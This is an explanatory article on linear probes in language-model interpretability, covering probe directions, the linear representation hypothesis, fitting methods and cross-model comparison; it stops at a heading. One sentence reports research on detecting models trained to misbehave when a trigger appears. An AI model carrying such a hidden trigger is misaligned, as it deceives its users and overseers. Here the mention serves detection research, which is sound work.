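# Linear probe directions as a way to compare features between a trained model and a reference model

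## What is a linear probe, and why would its weights stand for a feature?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a comment is toxic. Fitting produces one weight for each number in the activation, and together the weights form a vector with a direction. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often treat that direction as standing for the property. They can then use it to compare two models. For example, after a company trains a chatbot to stop producing toxic text, researchers can use a toxicity probe to check whether the model's activations still differ between toxic and harmless text, and whether they differ along the same direction as before.

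This assumes that a vector of fitted weights corresponds to something in the model. There are good reasons to think it often does, but there are some clear exceptions.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position for a given input.

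In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention's output is added. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, then transforms $h'_\ell$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and most researchers fit their probes there because every later layer takes its input from it.

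There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream, such as the seventeenth, to track toxicity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why through the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, which are like the residual stream in this respect. If all the vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and $M^{-1}$ is applied before the next set of weights, every coordinate changes but the model computes exactly what it did before. A direction can combine all the numbers, so it is a more plausible place to look for toxicity.

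### The probe and its direction

To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs with labels (toxic = 1, harmless = 0), runs them through the model and saves the activation $x$ from one layer for each. The probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

and, for a yes-or-no property, a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The fitting procedure adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the probe cannot teach the model anything.

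Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and fitting the probe gives $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. The activation $(2, 1)$ scores $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$, and $(-2, 4)$ also scores $-6 + 16 - 5 = 5$. The scores match because the step from the first activation to the second, $(-4, 3)$, is at right angles to $w$, and such a step never changes the score. Dividing $w$ by its length, 5, gives the probe direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. Moving along this direction changes the score. For example, adding the vector to $(2, 1)$ gives $(2.6, 1.8)$, and the score rises from 5 to 10.

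The score is $\lVert w \rVert\,(\hat{w} \cdot x) + b$, where $\hat{w}$ is the probe direction and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. The direction determines which differences between activations affect the score, while the length and $b$ determine only how steeply the probability rises and where it crosses one half. An activation with 4,096 numbers can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

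The property a probe's direction picks out depends heavily on the labels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the examples are only names, some of politicians and some of other people, the probe cannot distinguish a "politician" feature from one that responds to all political content. If the negative examples are random words instead, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". Either probe might score very well on its own test set.

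Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not firmly commit to any of them. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. A workable definition between these is that a feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents internally. Under that definition, a probe direction is only a candidate until someone shows that it corresponds to a feature.

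### The linear representation hypothesis

The main reason for taking the candidate seriously is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The phrase was rare until recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and they credit Elhage and colleagues with the surge. In Elhage and colleagues' version, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and a strength $z_i$ that varies with the input, and the activation is the sum

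$$x = z_1W_1 + z_2W_2 + z_3W_3 + \dots$$

The way networks compute is part of the case for this picture. A neuron in the next layer takes a dot product of its input with its own weights and then applies a nonlinear function. If a feature lies along a direction, the neuron can detect it with that dot product, which is the same operation a probe performs. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem that any feature a transformer reads through a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context. The paper also describes a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output stage. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. The model was using information that did not lie along directions a linear probe could find.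 Ordinary transformers contain nonlinear MLPs at every layer, so the theorem allows them to have such features too.

The sum also lets features vary independently, since changing $z_1$ doesn't affect the other terms, and a model can combine features that have not appeared together before. A high-dimensional space can hold far more features than its number of dimensions, $d$. Only $d$ directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for dot products to recover them all to within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

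Third, adding a direction to the activations can change what the model does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates this claim from two others that are also called the linear representation hypothesis. One is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" lie along one line, and the other is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The paper defines a direction for a concept by comparing contexts that differ only in that concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". It proves that adding such a direction, where one exists, raises the probability of the female word relative to the male one without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the output is in French.

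Training may also explain why models represent concepts linearly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified mathematical model of language and found that next-word prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together push concepts towards linear form. They confirmed some of the simplified model's predictions in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta.

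Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park and of Jiang apply only to the last layer, just before the model converts its activation into word probabilities, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch. The theory is encouraging for probing, but it doesn't justify probing a middle layer such as layer 15.

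Even where the hypothesis holds exactly, the probe's weights need not match the direction along which the model stores the feature. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents "cat" by the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" by $(1, 1)$. A text with cat-strength $c$ and happy-strength $h$ then has the activation $(c + h, h)$. To recover $c$ without picking up $h$, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$, at 45 degrees to the "cat" direction. Garg and colleagues call $(1, 0)$ the representation vector and $(1, -1)$ the probe vector. A probe can also pick up a correlated feature. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for one could absorb information about the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that the two kinds of vector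 are different mathematical objects, which change by different rules when the coordinates change. Software stores both as plain lists of numbers, so the difference is easy to miss.

Not all features are straight lines. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Yao and colleagues note that no single direction can represent that two-dimensional structure. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, can store a token's position in concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses a weaker form, in which an activation is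 a sum of some straight components and some curved or multidimensional ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes some curved arrangements in which one direction still separates the classes, and others in which the best direction turns as the underlying quantity changes, so a probe needs at least two dimensions.

Sometimes a linear probe fails because of the feature the researcher chose. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed the same model and board for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

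### From measuring layers to using the weights

Researchers at first paid little attention to the direction of a probe's weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes' error rates to study what each layer of an image classifier contributes, and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. They fitted a probe at the input of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and after each of its 16 blocks. The error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at every block but one.

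Later work used the weights themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues used a trained probe to steer a model's behaviour in 2018, and Dalvi and colleagues used probe weights in 2019 to find the individual neurons that carry a concept. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from activations by projecting out the directions that probes found. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the weights of a probe for English versus French as representing the concept itself.

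Saying that a probe's weights stand for a feature is a much stronger claim than saying that the probe is accurate. Different fitting methods often produce probes that are equally accurate but point in different directions. A property can also be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, even if the model doesn't use it.

### The trained model and its reference model

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A comparison between models changes the model and keeps the other three as constant as possible. The trained model is the one whose changes the researcher wants to measure, typically after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The researcher compares it with a reference model. There are three common choices of reference model, and each suits a different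 question.

One possible reference model is an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model from before the training being studied. A researcher might compare a chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests with the model its developers started from. The comparison is meant to show what that training changed. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, commonly keeps the same starting checkpoint frozen as a reference and discourages the new model from moving too far from it. Researchers can also compare checkpoints within pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a study that probed successive checkpoints and found that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early on.

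Probing an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights, helps show how much of a probe's success depends on training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the random layers. So an accurate probe on the trained network would not, on its own, show that training had made the digits decodable.

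The remaining choice is an independently trained model, such as a second network with the same design and data but different random starting weights, or a model from another company. The question is then whether a feature, and the way the model lays it out, would appear again in another run, and it may not. In Saurez and colleagues' experiment with the nonlinear output stage, only some random seeds led the model to arrange its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. Beyond the Black Box does report a theorem that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them, but the theorem requires specific conditions, and separately trained models rarely match that exactly. Alain and Bengio also observe that two separately trained networks may give entirely different roles to corresponding neurons, so a probe direction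 copied number by number from one into the other means nothing until someone finds a way to match up their coordinates.

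## Why do different fitting methods give different directions for the same feature?

A fine-tuned model inherits the coordinates of the checkpoint it was trained from, so a researcher can fit a probe to each model and measure the angle between the two directions. That angle depends on the fitting method as well as on the models. Two standard methods applied to the same model often give directions 60 or 70 degrees apart. A single method can also give directions that far apart on different samples of text.

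### The main recipes

The simplest recipe is the difference of means, also called the mean-shift or mass-mean direction. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

There is nothing to tune, and the spread of the activations around each mean plays no part.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does take the spread into account:

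$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the activation varies among examples of the same class and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse puts less weight on combinations of numbers that vary a lot within a class and more on those that stay nearly constant. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no other classifier does better.

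Logistic regression has no closed formula for its weights. A computer searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones. The sum penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The last term is L2 regularisation, a penalty on long weight vectors, and a smaller $C$ makes it stronger.

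Researchers usually add the penalty to prevent overfitting, but it also turns the direction. With no penalty and plenty of Gaussian data, logistic regression arrives at the LDA direction. With a very strong penalty the weights stay close to zero, so every example pulls on them about equally hard, and the pulls add up to the difference of means. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, note this limit for data that are centred and have equal numbers in each class. They also give a formula that moves smoothly between LDA and the difference of means:

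$$\Sigma(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_W + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}{d}\,I, \qquad w(\gamma) = \Sigma(\gamma)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The fraction $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/d$ is the average variance of the activation's $d$ numbers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula gives LDA. At $\gamma = 1$ the matrix scales all directions equally, so only the difference of means is left. Statisticians call this method shrinkage.

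The line continues beyond the difference of means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use an older method called continuum regression, which looks for the direction that maximises

$$(\text{squared correlation with the label}) \times (\text{variance along the direction})^{p}$$

With $p = 0$, only prediction of the label matters, which gives the LDA direction. With $p = 1$, the result is the difference of means. As $p$ grows, the direction turns towards the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, regardless of the labels. The difference of means is therefore a compromise between predicting the label and choosing a direction along which the activations vary a lot.

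### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that the class means differ by $(1, 0)$. On average, then, only the first number depends on the class. Within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so when one is unusually high the other tends to be high too. LDA gives

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

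Scaled to length one, this is about $(0.78, -0.62)$, some 39 degrees from the difference of means.

The second number has the same average in both classes, but it gets a large weight because it shares noise with the first. When the second number is high, the first is probably too high, so subtracting 0.8 times the second removes much of the noise in the first. With weights $(1, -0.8)$, the gap between the classes' mean scores is still 1, but the standard deviation of the scores within each class falls from 1 to 0.6.

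Separation, the gap between the mean scores divided by that standard deviation, rises from 1.00 to 1.67. If the activations are Gaussian, the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Shrinkage gives an intermediate direction. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are proportional to $(1, -0.4)$, at 22 degrees.

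Now suppose that fine-tuning removes the correlation and changes nothing else.

| Probe | Separation and AUC before | Separation and AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, $(1, 0)$ | 1.00, 0.76 | 1.00, 0.76 |
| Original LDA probe, $(0.78, -0.62)$ | 1.67, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.71 |
| LDA probe refitted after training, $(1, 0)$ | – | 1.00, 0.76 |

Fitting an LDA probe to each model would show that the direction had turned by 39 degrees, while the difference of means would show no change. Both results are correct. The class means stayed where they were, but the noise around them changed shape, and only LDA takes that shape into account.

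In a more extreme case, the correlation goes from 0.8 to −0.8. The LDA direction then turns by 77 degrees, while the class means, the separation and the AUC of the best probe stay the same. So the rotation of an LDA or logistic probe between a reference model and a trained model is not enough to show that the feature has moved. The researcher also has to check whether the class means moved.

The difference of means has the opposite weakness. Its AUC can stay the same when a property becomes harder to decode. In the table, it stays at 0.76 while the AUC of the best linear probe falls from 0.88 to 0.76.

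### Extracting a signal and describing it

Neuroscientists met this problem first. They train classifiers to predict from brain recordings what a person is doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a large weight does not necessarily mean the corresponding brain region is involved. In their example, a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function and miss tissue that is involved in it.

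In one example with two recording channels, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's correlation with the label is only 0.04, but using it raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that recover a signal from the data an extraction filter, and the way the signal shows up in the data an activation pattern. Garg and colleagues' probe vector and representation vector, from the "cat" and "happy" example, are a filter and a pattern in this sense. For a single probe with weights $w$, the pattern is

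$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Applied to the LDA direction in the worked example, this gives back a multiple of $(1, 0)$. That is no accident, since the pattern of an LDA probe is always the difference of means. For regularised logistic regression the match is only approximate.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 recordings from 64 channels, using a signal whose true pattern they knew. The weights of ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Regularisation raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. The patterns computed from these weights reached 0.96 or more and varied much less between datasets. Haufe and colleagues warn that regularisation does not make the weights interpretable. For example, a filter with only a few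 nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

Like probe weights, patterns can absorb a correlated feature, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two features. They add that a very strong nuisance signal can dominate the pattern even when it correlates only slightly with the label. Fel and colleagues' argument for the difference of means assumes that the feature varies independently of everything else in the data used to find it. Matched pairs of examples can come close to meeting this assumption, but texts that a researcher has only sorted into two groups usually won't.

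Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, make a closely related distinction for language models. They work with pairs of sentences such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", with activations $x^+$ and $x^-$. A probe can find a boundary that puts the two on opposite sides, in which case its direction is the boundary's normal vector $n$, the vector at right angles to it. Or it can find the translation $t$ that carries one sentence's activation to the other's:

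$$x^+ = x^- + \alpha t$$

If all other features are uncorrelated with this one and at right angles to it, $n$ and $t$ are the same. If another feature is not at right angles to $t$, the boundary tilts to follow that feature, and $n$ turns away from $t$. In the worked example, $n$ is $(0.78, -0.62)$ and $t$ is $(1, 0)$. A researcher needs $n$ to predict the label, and $t$ to change the feature's value in the model by adding a vector to the activations.

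Schouten and Bloem tried to find $n$ and $t$ separately. Adding the two activations in each pair should cancel the feature along $n$, and subtracting them should make it stand out along $t$. They therefore looked for the direction in which the sums vary least and the direction in which the differences vary most, each relative to the original activations. The two searches turned out to be the same calculation with the sign reversed, so the method gives $n = t$ whether or not the two directions are the same in the model. They leave finding a method that can separate the two directions to future work.

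### How much real probes disagree

In real models, the angle between a probe's weights and its pattern is often larger than 39 degrees. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes, across 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The median was 0.30 (about 73 degrees) in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 (about 77 degrees) in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. Alpman and Altun found a similar gap for logistic regression when they chose $C$ for accuracy on held-out data. The cosine between the weights and the difference of means ranged from 0.34 to 0.52 across four tasks.

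Some of this disagreement comes from correlated noise, as in the worked example, and some from too little data. An activation with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few hundred examples are far too few to estimate these accurately, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors, especially in directions where the activations hardly vary. The difference of means requires estimating only 4,096 averages for each class.

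Alpman and Altun split their training data into halves of 54 to 150 examples and fitted a probe to each half. With mild shrinkage ($\gamma = 0.3$), the two probes had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18, although they came from the same model, layer and task. When they used the difference of means instead, the cosine was 0.78 to 0.97.

In the worked example LDA was much more accurate than the difference of means, but there the covariance was known exactly. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, the difference of means beat LDA with almost no shrinkage on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether statements are true, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.85. Strong but incomplete shrinkage ($\gamma = 0.9$) reached 0.93 there, so the covariance did contain useful information once the estimate was steady enough to use. (The most accurate recipe on one model is not always the one that carries over best to another.)

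Toxicity probes show the same instability. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten logistic probes to one layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, each on a different set of 500 examples. The cosines between pairs of probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33 and averaged 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Probes fitted this way can still classify well. Two such probes had an average AUC of 0.957 after Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments.

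A cosine of 0.25 is also far above chance. Two random directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the ten probes clearly share something. If each probe is a common direction plus independent error, a cosine of 0.25 puts each one about 60 degrees from the common direction, and the average of all ten would be about 29 degrees from it.

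Wehner and Fritz give three reasons why the directions vary: the samples differ, many directions in a high-dimensional space classify about equally well, and fitting on different samples leads to different local minima. The first two are convincing, but the third can't be right, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one minimum for any given sample.

Suppose a researcher fits one toxicity probe to the reference model and another to the trained model, on different samples of 500 texts, and finds an angle of 75 degrees between them. Wehner and Fritz got the same angle without changing the model. Using the same texts for both models helps, because the two probes then share many of their sampling errors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives some idea of how much. It fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth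 of the data each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training examples. The median cosine for the least similar pair was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, which is an angle of more than 30 degrees. For the difference of means, the median cosine was 0.99. A researcher should therefore refit the probe several times on the reference model alone, and measure how much its direction changes, before interpreting a rotation between the two models.

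Even the difference of means depends on how the researcher words the examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for finding a direction for the same behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The differences of means pointed in different directions, but adding them to the activations changed the model's behaviour about equally well. More data would not make these directions agree, because the underlying averages differ between prompt types.

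Methods that work without labels are even less constrained. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. Unlike L2-regularised logistic regression, it can find different directions from different starting points. Schouten and Bloem ran it from 30 random starting points on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, and its accuracy ranged from 51% to 68%. Results from their own method suggest a likely reason. The direction with the strongest contrast on COPA tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second strongest predicted whether the answer was correct, with 70% accuracy.

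### Standardisation, layer and position

Before fitting a probe, researchers often standardise the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma_j$. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised activations. To get weights for the original activations, researchers have to divide each weight by the corresponding $\sigma_j$.

Suppose the two numbers in an activation have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the probe's weights after standardising are $(1, 1)$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives weights of $(0.1, 1)$ on the original scale, which point almost entirely along the second axis. If $(1, 1)$ is instead a translation, a step to add to the standardised activation, the researcher has to multiply by the standard deviations. This gives $(10, 1)$, which points almost entirely along the first axis. Yao and colleagues point out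 this difference between the two kinds of vector. It matters when comparing models because, if a researcher standardises each model with its own standard deviations, identical lists of weights can stand for different directions. Converting both lists to the original scale avoids this.

Standardising the activations can change a probe's direction even after the weights are converted back to the original scale. LDA without shrinkage gives the same direction either way. But an L2 penalty discourages large weights, and a coordinate that barely varies needs a large weight to affect the score. Standardising removes that need, so a regularised probe can make more use of such coordinates. The difference of means also changes. If the researcher computes it on standardised activations and converts it back as a set of weights, each entry becomes $\Delta\mu_j / \sigma_j^2$, which is close to what LDA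 would give if it ignored all correlations between coordinates.

Comparing probes from different layers can also produce a difference that looks like an effect of training. Wehner and Fritz fitted a probe at every layer, picked layer 20 because it had the highest AUC on validation data, and used that layer for all their experiments. Alpman and Altun set the depth in advance, at 60% of the way through each model. Either rule works for a comparison as long as the layer is the same in both models. If a researcher picks the best layer separately for each model and gets layer 20 in one and layer 17 in the other, the angle between the probes reflects both training and the ordinary difference between layers.

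Token position also matters. Wehner and Fritz averaged the activations over all the tokens of the model's response, while Alpman and Altun used only the last token of the prompt. Schouten and Bloem found large differences even between neighboring tokens. They tested the first principal component of the differences between paired activations on statements about which country a city is in. At the token that contained the answer, this direction separated true from false statements with 99% accuracy. At the full stop that followed, its accuracy fell to 51%, while the second principal component reached 97%.

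## How can a direction from one model be compared with a direction from another?

The angle between two models' probe directions is meaningful only if both directions are expressed in the same coordinates. A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary, so the angle may mean nothing even if a researcher uses the same fitting method, texts, layer and token position for both models.

### The same function in different coordinates

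Two networks can compute the same function but represent the same feature along different directions. Suppose a layer's activations have two numbers, and the next layer takes their dot product with the weights $(3, 4)$. For the activation $(2, 1)$, the result is $6 + 4 = 10$. Now rotate every activation and the weights by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The activation becomes $(-1, 2)$, the weights become $(-4, 3)$, and the result is still $4 + 6 = 10$, so the network's output does not change. But if toxic and harmless texts differed along $(1, 0)$ before the rotation, they now differ along $(0, 1)$, and the cosine between these two directions is zero.

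The same holds in any number of dimensions, as in Elhage and colleagues' word-embedding example. A transformer's whole residual stream rotates only if every layer that adds to it also rotates its output.

The vectors inside an attention head can also change without affecting what the model computes. A head decides which tokens to draw on by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that, in a standard head, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. Such a matrix can stretch the vectors as well as rotate them, so it can change the angles between keys. The operation does not change the residual stream, so angles are safer to measure there.

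Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive which changes of coordinates a probe should be insensitive to. They start from two models that give identical outputs for every input, and look at the last layer, where a matrix converts the activation into a score for each word. If neither model has redundant dimensions there, they prove, an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. If the output scores include a constant for each word, the map can also include a shift:

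$$h' = Ah + b$$

Since the two models behave identically, a claim about what they represent should not depend on which set of coordinates a researcher has. Linear probes meet this requirement. For any probe with weights $w$ on the first model, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and a suitable constant gives every input the same score on the second. Probes that use only a few chosen coordinates or products of coordinates do not meet it. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe with 50 terms, changed the coordinates and refitted it with the same 50 terms. Its $R^2$ fell to −18, where 1 is a perfect fit and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the mean. A full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates by formula, gave the same scores to within about $10^{-11}$.

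A researcher can therefore fit a separate probe to each of two models and compare the probes' AUCs without matching the models' coordinates, but cannot compare the probes' weights this way. Regularisation complicates this slightly because, as Yao and colleagues note, a probe with an L2 penalty keeps its scores when the coordinates rotate but not when they stretch. Lee and Kondor's proof covers only the last layer, and they acknowledge that middle layers may have different or only approximate symmetries.

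### A fine-tuned model and its parent

A fine-tuned model keeps roughly the same coordinates as its parent, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and doesn't reward rotating the whole residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares base models with successors that a developer had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In a preliminary run, the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the same prompt had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions for detecting the trigger carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases.

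Direct comparison is therefore reasonable for a model and its parent, but it isn't exact. Fine-tuning can rotate part of the coordinate system while later layers adapt to the change. If the toxicity direction rotates by 30 degrees, which is within the range that Tsatsos found for a similar direction, the surrounding part of the coordinate system may have rotated with it. Measuring the rotation of some unrelated directions, such as one for prompt length, helps to check this. If they rotate just as far, the angle is little evidence of a change specific to toxicity.

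Yao and colleagues accept that the angle is a fact about the particular weights a researcher has, however many equivalent sets exist. They add that anyone who attributes the angle to something more general, such as a fine-tuning method, has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

### Scaling and the choice of inner product

A cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, because they have the same first coordinate and it is now much larger than the second.

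Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. Tsatsos computed the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts in each base model and its successor, using eight overlapping subsets of the prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine between the two models' differences ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets on the original scale. When Tsatsos first divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, the cosine averaged 0.82 and varied very little. For Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine averaged 0.98 on the original scale and 0.86 after scaling, angles of about 13 and 31 degrees.

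Probe weights can be compared after converting them to the original scale, but a few coordinates can dominate the result if the directions are differences of means. Dividing both models' activations by the reference model's standard deviations avoids this and keeps them in one coordinate system. In Tsatsos's data, using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers used, although the change could be larger if training greatly altered the spread of some coordinates.

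Dividing by standard deviations is still a choice, and training does not dictate one. Park and colleagues show this for the last layer, where the probability of a word $y$ after a text $x$ is proportional to

$$e^{\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)}$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the model's output vector for the word $y$. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the activations by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both sets of coordinates, but the angles between directions can be completely different.

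To choose between coordinate systems, Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, to be at right angles. They call an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that meets this requirement a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves many possibilities, and they choose the simplest without claiming a principle for doing so:

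$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. If $A$ changes the output vectors, it changes their covariance too, and the two effects cancel:

$$(Au)^\top \left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,A^\top\right)^{-1} (Av) = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can bring them even closer to a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should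 not.

The causal inner product makes angles within a model independent of the coordinates, so a researcher could check whether the angle between the "French" and "female" directions is the same in two models. Its more basic limitation for comparing models is that it does not determine which direction in one model corresponds to "French" in the other. It also relies on pairs of single words, such as "king" and "queen", which do not exist for a property such as the truth of a statement.

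### What to hold equal

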